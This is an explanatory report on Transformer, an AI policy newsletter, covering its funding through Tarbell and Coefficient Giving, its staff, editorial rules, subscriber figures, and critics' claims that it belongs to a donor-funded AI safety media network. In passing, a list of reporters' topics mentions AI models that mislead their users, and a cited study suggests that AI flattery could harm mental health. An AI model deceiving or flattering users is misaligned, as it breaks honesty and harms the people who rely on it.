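# How Transformer, the AI policy publication, has been received: readers, supporters and critics

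## What Transformer is and who pays for it

Transformer is an online publication about AI policy and AI safety. It shares its name with the neural network design behind most chatbots. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist in London, edits it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism (Tarbell), an American nonprofit, publishes it and also funds fellowships and grants for reporters at other news organisations. Most of Transformer's money comes from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The foundation was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

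Much of the argument about Transformer is about this funding, which critics take as a sign that the publication belongs to a media network paid for by AI safety donors. Many of those critics are talking about Tarbell, or about effective altruism in general, so it helps to distinguish the three.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find out where money and work do the most good. Their main causes include reducing catastrophic risk from AI, along with older ones such as global health and animal welfare. Coefficient Giving is close to the movement, and Hashim once worked for one of its central organisations. Accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI quickly and governments to regulate it little, take the opposing side in most AI policy disputes. They include investors, company leaders and government officials, though not all of them would call themselves accelerationists.

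### From a private briefing to a newsroom

Transformer began as a private weekly summary of AI news, which Hashim sent for about a year to hundreds of people who worked on AI in government, universities and nonprofits. In May 2024 he opened it to everyone. His announcement on Transformer described a weekly briefing for policymakers with a focus on AI safety. The newsletter would be "unashamedly opinionated", like The Economist, and he thought that AI was a very big deal, that it needed regulation and that the powers behind it needed more scrutiny. The four articles that came with the announcement covered Meta's AI lobbyists, the departure of safety-minded staff from OpenAI, remarks by a leading figure at Alliance for the Future (a group that campaigned against AI regulation), and the quarrel between "AI ethics" and "AI safety" researchers, which Hashim thought a convenient distraction for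 large technology companies.

In the same post he listed his conflicts of interest. He was then a journalist-in-residence at Tarbell, which got part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. He had also advised many AI safety organisations on communications and been head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism. He said neither Tarbell nor Open Philanthropy had any control over what he wrote, "but the potential for bias is there".

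The rest of his career has been in journalism, as a reporter and editor at The Economist, the technology news site Protocol and the financial newsletter Finimize. His residency at Tarbell later became a permanent job, and he now edits Transformer and sits on Tarbell's leadership team. Critics can easily find his link to effective altruism, because he announced it in his first public post and his biography on the site still includes it.

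For its first year, Transformer was mostly the work of one person. In April 2025 it advertised for a managing editor and a reporter, and in September 2025 Hashim relaunched the newsletter as "Transformer 2.0", with a staff, more reported features and a section for outside opinion. Jasper Jackson, who had earlier worked at the Guardian and the New Statesman, joined from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism as managing editor. Celia Ford, who has a doctorate in neuroscience and had written for Vox and Wired, became the reporter in the San Francisco Bay Area. Jamie Condliffe, a former editor of DealBook at the New York Times, took charge of the opinion section. Hashim wrote in the relaunch post that this section should carry a diverse range of expert views.

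Veronica Irwin, who had covered cryptocurrency regulation for the news site Unchained, then joined in February to cover Washington (Roush, 2026, *Transformer hires Irwin as senior AI policy reporter*). Oliver Kemp, the head of audience and another recruit from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, was the first person hired for a job other than writing or editing. He brought the team to six, and Transformer's About page still listed the same six people in October 2026. Only Hashim's biography includes a job at an effective altruist organisation, though Ford was a fellow at Future Perfect, a section of Vox inspired by the movement.

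### How the money reaches Transformer

Coefficient Giving funds Tarbell, which employs Transformer's staff and covers its costs. Little or none of Transformer's funding comes from readers. In 2024 Hashim said that Tarbell's support allowed everything on the site to be free to read.

Tarbell is older than Transformer and does more than publish it. Cillian Crosson founded it in 2022, after going through Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for new nonprofits. Its best-known programme is its fellowship. According to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page, fellows train in AI and journalism for three months, then spend nine months at a newsroom such as Time or MIT Technology Review. Tarbell also makes small grants for individual stories and pays for residencies for senior writers.

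In October 2026 Tarbell, which publishes Transformer, added a much larger scheme. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported for Semafor that Tarbell, which he described as close to the AI safety movement, would give $10 million to mainstream and independent outlets by the end of 2027. The first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton present for the American public broadcaster NPR, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. NPR is to get a further $250,000 separately. None of this money is for Transformer, but the scheme has drawn attention to Tarbell.

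The fullest public record of Tarbell's income is Trace, a database of AI safety grants run by the charitable funding platform Manifund. In November 2026, its *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* entry listed 17 grants from 11 funders, totaling $25,993,457.

| Funder | Recorded grants to Tarbell, 2022–26 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8% |
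| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 1% |
| Seven small private donors | $39,193 | under 1% |

Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has long donated to AI safety work. The EA Infrastructure Fund pays for projects that build the effective altruism movement, and the Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The Washington Examiner pointed out in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* that the Future of Life Institute has taken money from Open Philanthropy. Almost all of the recorded money therefore comes from donors who regard advanced AI as a serious danger.

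The figures are good enough to show who the main funders are, but they are not audited. *Announcing Trace* explains that Trace collects grants from public sources and fills some gaps with rough estimates, which it marks. The total still includes $28,650 that Tarbell raised on Manifund's site and returned in September 2026. Tarbell was protesting Manifund's decision to hire Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

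Trace also omits seven Tarbell funders listed in the Civic Tech Field Guide's July 2026 entry, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, including ACX Grants and the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. Counting their gifts would lower Coefficient Giving's share a little. But the calculated share could also be too low, since Manifund warns that Coefficient Giving's public list of grants understates what it gives to AI causes.

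All of these sums are for Tarbell as a whole. Trace has no separate total for Transformer, and the Tarbell Center gave no figure for it either when it appealed for another $6.4 million in 2025. Growing Transformer was one of five aims in that appeal, along with a bigger fellowship and more grants. Transformer says Coefficient Giving is its main funder, but doesn't give an amount or a percentage.

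Transformer's job advertisements give a rough idea of its budget. It offered $100,000 to $145,000 for the managing editor and $65,000 to $90,000 for the first reporter. *We're hiring a policy reporter*, from late 2025, offered $90,000 to $120,000, and *We're hiring a Head of Audience*, from April 2026, offered $92,000 to $128,000 to candidates in the United States. Together, the four salaries come to between $347,000 and $483,000 a year, not counting pay for Hashim and Condliffe, freelance fees, benefits and offices. Actual salaries may differ, but even twice the higher total would be under a million dollars a year, so most of Tarbell's money has probably gone to its other programmes.

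The way donors and grant trackers classify Tarbell suggests that people who give to AI safety see it as part of that work and not only as a journalism charity. Open Philanthropy made an early grant of $575,000 to Training for Good, an organisation that Crosson had co-founded, mainly to support the Tarbell Fellowship. It placed the grant under its work on enlarging the community of people who try to reduce global catastrophic risks. It later raised the sum to $999,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good — Operating Costs and Tarbell Fellowship*. Manifund files Tarbell under "AI safety fieldbuilding" and under policy and advocacy. Neither label is evidence of what Transformer's reporters write, and the Open Philanthropy grant was for the fellowship.

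Tarbell and Transformer also share people. Hashim helps lead both. The two people recruited in 2025 were to spend 10% of their time on other Tarbell projects, such as mentoring fellows or assessing grants to other newsrooms, and Crosson interviewed the finalists for those jobs. Transformer's two later job advertisements do not mention this requirement, and they list final interviews with Transformer's own editors instead.

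### Stated views and editorial rules

Transformer is open about its outlook, which centers on "transformative AI", meaning AI capable enough to change society radically. The editors believe there is a "non-negligible chance" that such systems are close, and a chance that they would pose risks to society as a whole. They do not claim to know how likely this is or when it might happen, but they think the odds over the coming decades are high enough to take seriously. On other questions they promise a range of opinions, and they say that staff and contributors disagree among themselves.

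In 2024 Hashim wrote that AI needs regulation. The current statement is more cautious and takes no position on regulation. Plenty of accelerationists would accept its first half, since they too expect AI to change everything. They are more likely to object to the emphasis on danger and to the stated aim of helping decision-makers "anticipate and steer" AI's effects on society, because they prefer to leave the industry alone.

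The outlook also plays a part in hiring. Transformer listed being "sympathetic to Transformer's core mission and views" among the qualities that would suit someone to the policy reporter's job, and it wanted a head of audience who took the possibility of transformative AI seriously. A specialist publication can reasonably want staff who think its subject matters, but this means the shared premise comes from recruitment as well as from the editor.

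The most important rule on money in Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* is an editorial firewall, under which funders do not choose stories, review them before publication or influence their content, conclusions or framing. Transformer claims the same independence from Tarbell, and adds that its articles do not represent the views of Tarbell, its fellows or its other grantees. Because Hashim is in the leadership of both, his independence from Tarbell as an editor depends on how he separates the two roles. The guide names no outside body that checks either promise. A firewall against interference in particular stories also does not address the complaint that funders shape coverage by choosing whom to fund.

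Transformer also promises to disclose the relationship whenever it reports on one of its funders or interviews someone who works there. As worded, the promise does not cover other organisations that the same funders support. This is a sizeable gap, because Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor in AI safety, and a reporter covering the field will often write about groups it funds.

The publication currently accepts no advertising or sponsorship, never takes payment from a company to write about it and does not run paid opinion pieces. It does publish articles by company representatives and states their affiliation. Staff may not own or bet on shares in individual companies that Transformer covers, or hold funds that specialise in AI, but they may hold broad index funds. Freelancers are exempt from the share ban but must tell their editor about any conflict of interest, and the editor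 decides whether to tell readers. These rules protect Transformer fairly well from the influence of the AI industry's money, but they also leave it more dependent on philanthropy than a publication with advertisers would be.

A narrower rule covers personal ties. A reporter with a significant conflict, such as a spouse at an AI company, may not cover that company directly and must disclose the conflict when writing about its competitors or the wider industry. But the guide limits these disclosures to romantic and financial relationships, and states that "a friendship, for instance, will not be disclosed". Taken literally, the rule would not require a reporter to mention a former employer either. Few newspapers ask reporters to declare friendships, but the omission matters somewhat more at Transformer because its editor used to handle communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism and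 advise AI safety groups, and is likely to know many of the people the publication covers.

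## Who reads Transformer and what supporters value in it

Transformer aims to reach people who make decisions about AI, but almost all the available information about its readers comes from Transformer itself or from Tarbell. The only outside count comes from the AI Whistleblowing Initiative (AIWI, 2025), which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI gave the figure while promoting a Transformer article that featured its work.

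| Date | Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | "Hundreds" | Transformer | People who received Hashim's private summary |
| September 2025 | "Thousands" | Transformer | Sign-ups for the weekly analysis |
| September 2025 | Over 6,000 | Tarbell, on Manifund | Subscribers |
| 2 December 2025 (AIWI's date) | Over 13,000 | AIWI | Subscribers |
| April 2026 | Over 11,000 | Transformer | Subscribers |

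AIWI's figure conflicts with Transformer's later one. If both were right, Transformer would have lost about 2,000 subscribers over the winter, yet in April it described the months since its relaunch as a period of growth. Neither organisation seems to have explained the difference. The date AIWI gives in brackets after its figure may also be the date of the article rather than of the count, since Transformer's Bluesky posts, as Lightnews (2025) reproduces them, place the article on or just before 3 December. Transformer's number is safer to use because it has access to its own mailing list.

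Transformer has lowered its subscriber target. In April 2025 it told applicants for the managing editor's job that it aimed for 40,000 subscribers within a year, and Tarbell repeated the figure in its funding appeal that September. A year after advertising the job, Transformer had a little over 10,000 subscribers, and its new target was more than 20,000 by the end of 2026.

The April count appears to be the latest public figure. Transformer had added about 5,000 subscribers in the previous seven months, or roughly 750 a month. At that rate it would have about 17,500 by the end of 2026, or about 24,000 if it instead kept growing by the same percentage. The target is therefore achievable, but without a newer figure nobody outside Transformer can tell whether the publication is on track.

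### What the subscriber count leaves out

Transformer is free, so its subscribers may include both people who read every issue and people who never open the emails. Open rates would help distinguish them, but Transformer has not published any. Public reactions are few. The *Transformer* page on Reletter, a commercial newsletter database, showed five posts from spring 2026 with 9 to 45 likes and at most five comments each. Some of those posts were only days old, and most people who read a newsletter by email never like posts on its website, so likes are a poor substitute for open rates.

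The count also excludes people who read Transformer without subscribing. Each weekly issue begins with a line for people whose colleagues forwarded it to them, and anyone can read the articles on the website.

Some of the growth may have come from advertising. The head of audience was to manage Transformer's "ongoing LinkedIn campaigns", which are paid advertising to attract subscribers, and to consider extending them to other platforms. Transformer has not said how many readers it gained this way. They may be the officials it wants to reach, but if advertising accounts for part of the growth, the growth is weaker evidence that readers recommend Transformer to one another.

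Given its aims, Transformer would gain more from a few hundred readers on congressional staff than from several thousand casual ones. It says its subscribers include senior officials in the American and British governments, leaders at every major AI company, and influential people in universities, think tanks and the media. It doesn't name them, which is normal for a mailing list, and it gives no breakdown by employer or country.

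Hashim was more modest in *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, a January 2025 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. He told Filan that lots of people in AI, lots of journalists and "quite a lot of policymakers" read the digest.

There is even less evidence for the claim of growth in Washington. In April 2026 Transformer reported "a particular expansion in DC" but gave no number. It had hired Irwin to put more effort into the city, and more coverage of Congress and the White House gives people who work there a reason to subscribe. But she had been in the job for only about two months by then, and her hiring doesn't show who reads Transformer.

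### A digest for people with little time

Hashim started Transformer because he could not find an AI newsletter as complete and quick as he wanted. He told Filan that newsletters from media organisations mostly promote their own articles, while others specialise in subjects such as fundraising deals or policy, so none covers everything. He gave most items about a sentence and a link, and wrote at greater length only about the biggest stories.

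This would suit a legislative aide or civil servant who covers AI as one of several subjects. They need to know when a bill has moved or a company has changed its policy, but can't spend a day each week finding out. When Transformer began to publish more articles in September 2025, it promised that subscribers would by default still get only two or occasionally three emails a week.

The digest is recognisably the same product two years on, though three people now write it. The 18 September issue, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), opened with three short items on a break-in at OpenAI by security researchers, the guest list for a state dinner with China's president, Xi Jinping, and Anthropic's statement that AI now leads more than a quarter of its research and development work. In the long analysis that followed, Hashim called President Trump's rejection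 of a slowdown in AI "terrible policy" and used opinion polls to argue that it was also bad politics. An aide who opens the email gets the news along with the editor's opinion of it. Hashim has never hidden that, and a reader who disagrees with him can still use the links.

Nobody seems to have compared the digest with its rivals for completeness or speed. The evidence that it is better comes from Hashim, who wrote in 2024 that many readers had told him it was their favourite AI newsletter.

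### What Hashim thinks AI journalism lacks

Supporters also argue more broadly that general newsrooms don't cover advanced AI well enough. Hashim made this argument in the same interview with Filan, recorded shortly before the 2024 American election.

His first explanation was that news organisations lacked the money to build up AI desks as fast as the technology was changing. He acknowledged that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal had reporters dedicated to AI, and that there was more coverage than he would have expected a couple of years earlier. But AI reporters had told him they had far more stories than time.

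The other problem, in his view, was that most journalists did not believe that systems able to do nearly everything a person can do were possible or close, and many took such claims for marketing. Many AI researchers did believe it, and some people at the research workshop where he was speaking thought there was a real chance of such systems by the end of the following year. Hashim thought the journalists' scepticism was justified up to a point, because technologists have so often promised to change the world and failed. He wanted reporters to treat such systems as a hypothetical and ask what would happen to the economy, politics or the climate if they arrived in two years.

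Filan had noticed that magazines ran sympathetic profiles of people who feared advanced AI, while political columnists ignored the subject. He doubted that any big column had asked whether Kamala Harris or Donald Trump would be better at preventing an AI catastrophe, though he noted in the transcript that one appeared a few days after the recording. Hashim replied that journalists treated beliefs about AI's dangers as "kooky interesting ideas" that they could describe without working out what would follow if they were true.

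Hashim also saw a gap that a small specialist publication could fill with few resources. People in AI policy often had good arguments they had never written down concisely. His example was compute thresholds, rules that apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Many experts could explain why they favoured these, but he had not seen the case made simply, so he wrote it himself. He was also pleased with an article he wrote with the journalist Garrison Lovely about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It examined what Hashim called very misleading claims about the bill by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. People had been arguing about them on Twitter, and he wanted a properly reported account.

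Tarbell made much the same argument in its 2025 appeal on Manifund, saying that even a busy technology desk will put product launches and funding deals ahead of slower developments, such as research findings or Chinese policy. One of the first features in Transformer's relaunch showed what a specialist could do instead. It was about whether the American government could stop chip smuggling by verifying where AI chips are. Members of both parties in Congress supported the idea and trade groups opposed it, so policy staff had an obvious use for the article.

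Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long newsletter on AI and shares Transformer's concerns about its dangers, was sceptical of the argument about resources. In a November 2025 review of Tarbell for his annual guide to nonprofits, reproduced on Manifund, he was unsure that AI journalism needed more investment, because there was "a lot more tech reporting and more every day" and he never had trouble finding material. But he thought better journalism was needed and that Tarbell's fellowships could help people get started for a modest sum. He said he would be fine with giving Tarbell a good deal more money. He focused mainly on the fellowships and did not discuss Transformer by name.

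Hashim's second complaint also applies less now. By September 2026 the leaders of all the major AI companies were calling for slower development, and a Politico poll that Hashim and colleagues cited found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The Guardian published an article by Hashim on the subject that same week. It is now hard for a newsroom to treat the idea as a curiosity. Transformer's willingness to take it seriously was unusual when he spoke to Filan but is probably less so now, so its detailed knowledge of policy is the stronger reason to read it.

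### Praise, citations and invitations

Public praise for Transformer by name is scarce, and little or none of it seems to come from the officials it most wants to reach. The clearest praise is in a comment by Charbel-Raphael Segerie on Tarbell's fundraising page at Manifund. He called the newsletter "a critical epistemic infrastructure for the community", meaning that people rely on it to know what is going on. Segerie heads a French AI safety organisation, so he shares Transformer's cause, and "the community" is presumably the one he works in. His comment is good evidence that AI safety people value the digest, but not that congressional offices do.

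Filan ended his interview by telling listeners they should "definitely check out" Transformer. This recommendation also came from inside the field. Filan disclosed that the episode was supported by the Long-Term Future Fund, a sister fund of the EA Infrastructure Fund, which has given money to Tarbell.

A more detailed endorsement concerns Tarbell's fellows, not Transformer itself. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell in September 2025. He wrote on Manifund that several journalists from its programme had interviewed him. Though frequently less experienced than their senior colleagues, they often asked better questions and wrote better articles, he said. They had read the research beforehand, made far fewer factual errors than he was used to, and pressed him on the limitations of the work. He added that by "better" he did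 not mean that they agreed with him.

Hobbhahn's comments are more useful than general praise because he describes what the reporters did, and a source is well placed to spot mistakes about his own research. He was also a donor with an interest in seeing AI risk covered. Another donor, Marcus Abramovitch, gave $7,500 but worried that Tarbell wanted to grow extremely quickly and had not been very cost-effective, though he said he had not done many calculations. Both men were assessing the charity and its reporters at news organisations other than Transformer.

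Other news organisations have also cited Transformer, though an editor can use a fact from it without approving of it. Transformer listed the New York Times, the Guardian, the Times, Politico, Axios, the Verge, Vox and TechCrunch among those that had cited it in its first year, and Tarbell added Semafor and the Financial Times. These citations make it likely that reporters elsewhere read Transformer. But neither Transformer nor Tarbell identified the articles, so it is unclear whether the reporters were following up exclusives, quoting Hashim's opinions or mentioning the publication in passing. Tarbell also told donors that Transformer had "positively influenced AI discourse", which a list of citations cannot establish.

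In early December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by the freelance journalist James Ball, reported that Anthropic was about to publish its whistleblowing policy, which would make it the second major AI company to do so, after OpenAI. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy*, dated 18 December 2025, confirmed that the policy was out and credited Ball with reporting it first. But AIWI was not a detached observer, because Ball had quoted its founder, Karl Koch, at length and had reported his account of a legal threat from an unnamed AI company.

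Invitations mainly show that other people think Hashim is worth hearing. In *Dario, Demis, Sam*, a podcast recorded on 7 April, Wright (2026) spent about four minutes on Transformer and its mission, then most of the remaining hour or so on the heads of the leading AI companies. Robert Wright, the host, is known for his books on religion and evolution and has a broader audience than AXRP. His interest in Hashim's assessment of Sam Altman or Elon Musk is a sign of Hashim's standing as a commentator, but it is not an endorsement of Transformer.

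## The charge that Transformer is part of a funded AI safety media network

Public criticism of Transformer itself is very hard to find. Critics have attacked effective altruism as a movement, and Tarbell for paying reporters at other news organisations, but no prominent critic seems to have published a case against Transformer or Hashim by name. Their arguments apply to Transformer only because Tarbell owns it and Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Some of them apply more strongly to Transformer than to their original target, others less.

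### Whom the critics name

The best-known version of the charge comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Roytburg (2025) reported for Fortune that Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", his name for a hidden network of effective altruists. Sacks relied on research by the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, and neither appears to have named Transformer or Hashim. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that by the following September the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", and that critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about the technology.

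Two other accounts from autumn 2026 describe a coordinated media effort. One concerns Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) accused the effective altruism movement of helping Coxon with a practised strategy for manipulating the media. Much of Goertzel's evidence concerned Coxon's past, including a $20,159 scholarship from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, though he admitted that the exact figure was "online gossip".

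Wang (2026) made a broader accusation in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper. He alleged that people in the effective altruism movement had planned a campaign for a government-ordered AI slowdown. He traced the movement's links to two nonprofits that had helped organise an open letter by 1,300 AI company employees, through past jobs, political donations and funders. He also used Transformer as a source, linking to its campaign finance tracker to show who funds one political committee.

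The groups with the most obvious motive to attack Transformer's funding are Leading the Future, a political committee with AI industry backing, and Build American AI, the policy organisation it funds. Transformer has investigated both. *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* was about what Build American AI had spent on advertisements to recruit supporters. In *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, the committee's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, disputed Transformer's facts rather than its funding, denying that the committee had ever received money from OpenAI.

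This silence doesn't prove that nobody objects. Transformer is small, and a reporter at NBC News is a more prominent target. Companies can also complain in private, as OpenAI did to NBC.

### Donors with a stake in the debate

The simplest argument is that people who want governments to restrain AI are paying for AI journalism that spreads their concerns. The Washington Examiner, a conservative publication, made this case against Tarbell's fellows in November 2025. It reviewed articles by that year's fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. Its examples included chatbots that might encourage self-harm, the security of sensitive data, deepfakes, models that mislead their users, cheating, bias and the energy use of data centres.

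The review is weak evidence of bias. The Examiner did not publish the number of articles it had read or the share on each topic, and it did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same newsrooms. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether Tarbell's money changed the coverage or the fellows were covering the same topics as other AI reporters in 2025. The list of topics is also very broad, and includes bias, cheating and energy use, which many people with no interest in effective altruism complain about.

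The Examiner did find a few positive stories, but it gave them little weight because the same reporters often wrote negative ones. For instance, a fellow at the South China Morning Post reported on a Chinese company whose research had become more efficient with AI, and a few days later on a study suggesting that flattery by AI models could harm mental health. One would expect any reporter who covers AI full time to write both kinds of story.

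The Examiner's argument about the quantity of coverage was stronger. Tarbell's fellowship grew from seven people in 2024 to 16 in 2025, and NBC News took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. Even if every story goes through the host newsroom's normal checks, the donors' money pays for more stories about AI than would otherwise exist. This is even more true of Transformer, because donors pay for the whole newsroom.

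In autumn 2025 NBC reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that had criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed in Semafor that OpenAI had then complained privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid the fellow who reported the story, and that the Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in the story, helped to fund Tarbell. NBC quietly added a disclosure. According to Tani, OpenAI was frustrated by who had paid for the reporting, not by the reporting itself. OpenAI declined to comment to him.

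OpenAI had a point about disclosure. The story presented the Future of Life Institute as a target of OpenAI's tactics, so readers were entitled to know that the institute had funded Tarbell. But the omission did not make the story wrong, and the institute is unlikely to control Tarbell, since it has provided only about 1% of Tarbell's recorded income.

Crosson, Tarbell's director, told Semafor that a strict firewall separated its funding from the fellows' work and that Tarbell never directed "coverage, assignments, or angles". He thought it telling that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's director of communications, was previously executive editor of Time, which has had four Tarbell fellows. She said the foundation had no involvement in coverage decisions, and she described its view that AI has enormous potential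 but could also pose unprecedented risks as common sense.

People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media also told Tani that fellows worked under those organisations' own editors. This is good evidence against the suggestion that donors dictate stories. Neither the Examiner nor Semafor reported a donor doing so.

Tani credited the fellows with real scoops but was still uneasy. With trust in the media at a record low, he thought editors might want to think twice about taking journalists paid by an outside group with a point of view. Semafor had taken a Tarbell fellow earlier that year, but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

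Crosson's defence doesn't directly apply to Transformer, because Transformer's editors work for Tarbell, whereas the NBC editors who decide what to publish do not. Transformer's readers therefore have to rely on its staff to keep their own promise of independence.

OpenAI's complaint about disclosure applies less to Transformer, which names its main funder and states its outlook on its website. However, Transformer promises a disclosure when it reports on "our funders" without specifying whether this includes Tarbell's smaller donors, so it is unclear whether an article about the Future of Life Institute would have to carry a note like the one NBC added.

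### Choosing whom to fund

A funder can also influence journalism by choosing which journalists to pay, without interfering in their stories. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, from June 2026, makes this argument most sharply. It criticizes Tarbell's grants for individual stories, which Dossier said averaged more than $7,600 an article and went as high as $20,000.

Dossier started from Tarbell's defence, which is that donors have no involvement, a panel of judges scores the applications and Tarbell's staff do not see stories before publication. But the staff make the final decision when the judges disagree, so they help decide which ideas get thousands of dollars and which get nothing before anyone has written a word. Dossier considered this editorial power "of the most consequential sort". It added that the published selection criteria nudge applicants towards subjects such as companies'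 safety pledges, dangerous capabilities and corporate wrongdoing.

Much of the article is invective, and Dossier did not identify anyone whom Tarbell had rejected for having the wrong views. But its reasoning holds up even if Crosson's assurances about editorial autonomy are entirely true, because a firewall restricts what a funder may do after awarding a grant, and selection happens before then.

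Tarbell has a more relevant reply, which concerns how it selects fellows. It says on its website, in a passage quoted by the Washington Examiner, that it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Outsiders can't check this without knowing who applied and who was turned away, and people can disagree about what counts as understanding AI. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is mostly hype might see the requirement to understand AI as a test of belief.

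The $10 million fund that Tani reported in October 2026 makes Tarbell's choices matter more. According to Abu-Fadel, whose summary of Tani's report was drafted with AI, Tarbell had previously committed about $400,000 over four years, in grants of $1,000 to $20,000. It now plans grants of $50,000 to $500,000, and possibly a few worth millions. The new fund is about 25 times the earlier total, and a single grant could pay for a team of reporters.

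*Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists Tarbell's funding priorities, including accountability reporting on the leading AI companies, investigations of lobbying and campaign finance, AI policy, incidents, China, the labour market and AI's "transformative potential". The last of these leaves room for positive stories. A newsroom that wanted to investigate the political spending of AI safety donors could reasonably apply under campaign finance, and funding that work would be Tarbell's best answer to Dossier. Applications are open until 11 December 2026, so it is too early to judge the fund by whom it supports.

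Crosson told Semafor that the fund would allow Tarbell to support a wider range of perspectives. He also described two firewalls, one between donors and Tarbell's work and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms it pays. Tarbell discloses donors who give more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support. Kevin Roose, whose podcast received the first grant, said that Tarbell had not interfered when his co-host, Casey Newton, worked with it at the newsletter Platformer. Roose is not neutral, but his account fits what people at other newsrooms have said, and it too addresses interference but not selection.

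Dossier's description of staff choosing between pitches doesn't fit Transformer, whose own editors choose its stories. The important choice came earlier, when Tarbell funded an editor whose views and background were already public. Coefficient Giving can also decide whether to continue its funding. Even without instructions from funders, an editor in that position would know that losing one of them could close the publication.

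This doesn't mean that Hashim writes what donors want to hear. He worked in effective altruism before he started Transformer, so his concern about AI didn't come from the grant. The selection effect works even when journalists are sincere. Without the money, he might hold the same opinions but have no newsroom, while an equally capable editor with different opinions may not find a comparable donor.

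### Ties to Anthropic

The last argument is that the coverage helps Anthropic. Dossier called Moskovitz "a major shareholder in Anthropic" and claimed that the company wanted regulation to keep out competitors. If both claims were true, Moskovitz, the man behind Transformer's main funder, could profit from journalism that argued for such rules.

The critics have not offered enough evidence for the shareholding. Dossier gave no source for it. Goertzel described Moskovitz as an early investor in Anthropic, and also cited no company document or financial filing. The two descriptions are not equivalent, since an early investor may have sold or given away the shares, or may never have had many. Tani wrote only that the foundation had "ties to Anthropic". The size and current ownership of any stake are therefore unconfirmed.

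Critics on the other side of the AI debate also object to effective altruism's closeness to Anthropic. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) called the company "basically an EA organization" and predicted that its stock market listing would bring the movement billions of dollars. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argued that the movement can't stop AI companies because of its ties to them, and wanted humanists to take the lead instead. Both were writing about the movement, not about Transformer or Tarbell.

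Their complaint is nearly the opposite of Sacks's. He thinks the movement's money is turning the public against the AI industry, while they think the movement is too entangled with the industry to oppose it. Dossier's theory would reconcile the two, because donors could favour one company while encouraging hostility to its rivals. But the theory would need evidence that the journalism treats Anthropic more gently than its rivals.

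Neither Crosson nor Bajekal addressed Anthropic shares in the statements Semafor published. Crosson said that journalists should investigate AI companies, "whether those of OpenAI, or anyone else". Tani noted that some of the fellows' work had been critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which counts against simple favouritism among the fellows, although he didn't say how much.

If Transformer follows its firewall rules, Moskovitz can't ask for a more favorable article about Anthropic or see one in advance. But the firewall wouldn't remove any financial interest he has in the company, and Transformer's disclosure rules don't mention companies in which a funder has invested. If his stake were confirmed, Transformer could easily address this by disclosing it in every article about Anthropic.

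The connection could also become closer. In March 2026 Transformer reported that Anthropic's employees might give large sums to nonprofits aligned with effective altruism. Tarbell is the sort of organisation that could receive some of that money.

### What Hashim has said

Hashim doesn't appear to have answered any of these critics directly. Crosson's statements to the Examiner and Semafor were about Tarbell and its fellows, so they aren't Hashim's defence of Transformer. Hashim discussed Transformer's mission with Robert Wright in April 2026, after the Examiner and Semafor articles, but Wright's published outline of the conversation had no segment on funding.

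Hashim's position has to be pieced together from what he and Transformer have published on their own initiative. In its ethics guide, Transformer formally promises independence. In his first public post, in 2024, Hashim also conceded that money might bias journalism even when funders don't control it. This goes further than anything Crosson told Semafor, and is close to what Dossier argued two years later. Hashim's remedy was to tell readers about the connection and let them judge.

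Transformer has asked for similar openness from political committees that share its concerns, in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Transformer itself only partly meets that standard, since it doesn't say how much its main funder gives.

### OpenAI's own gifts to newsrooms

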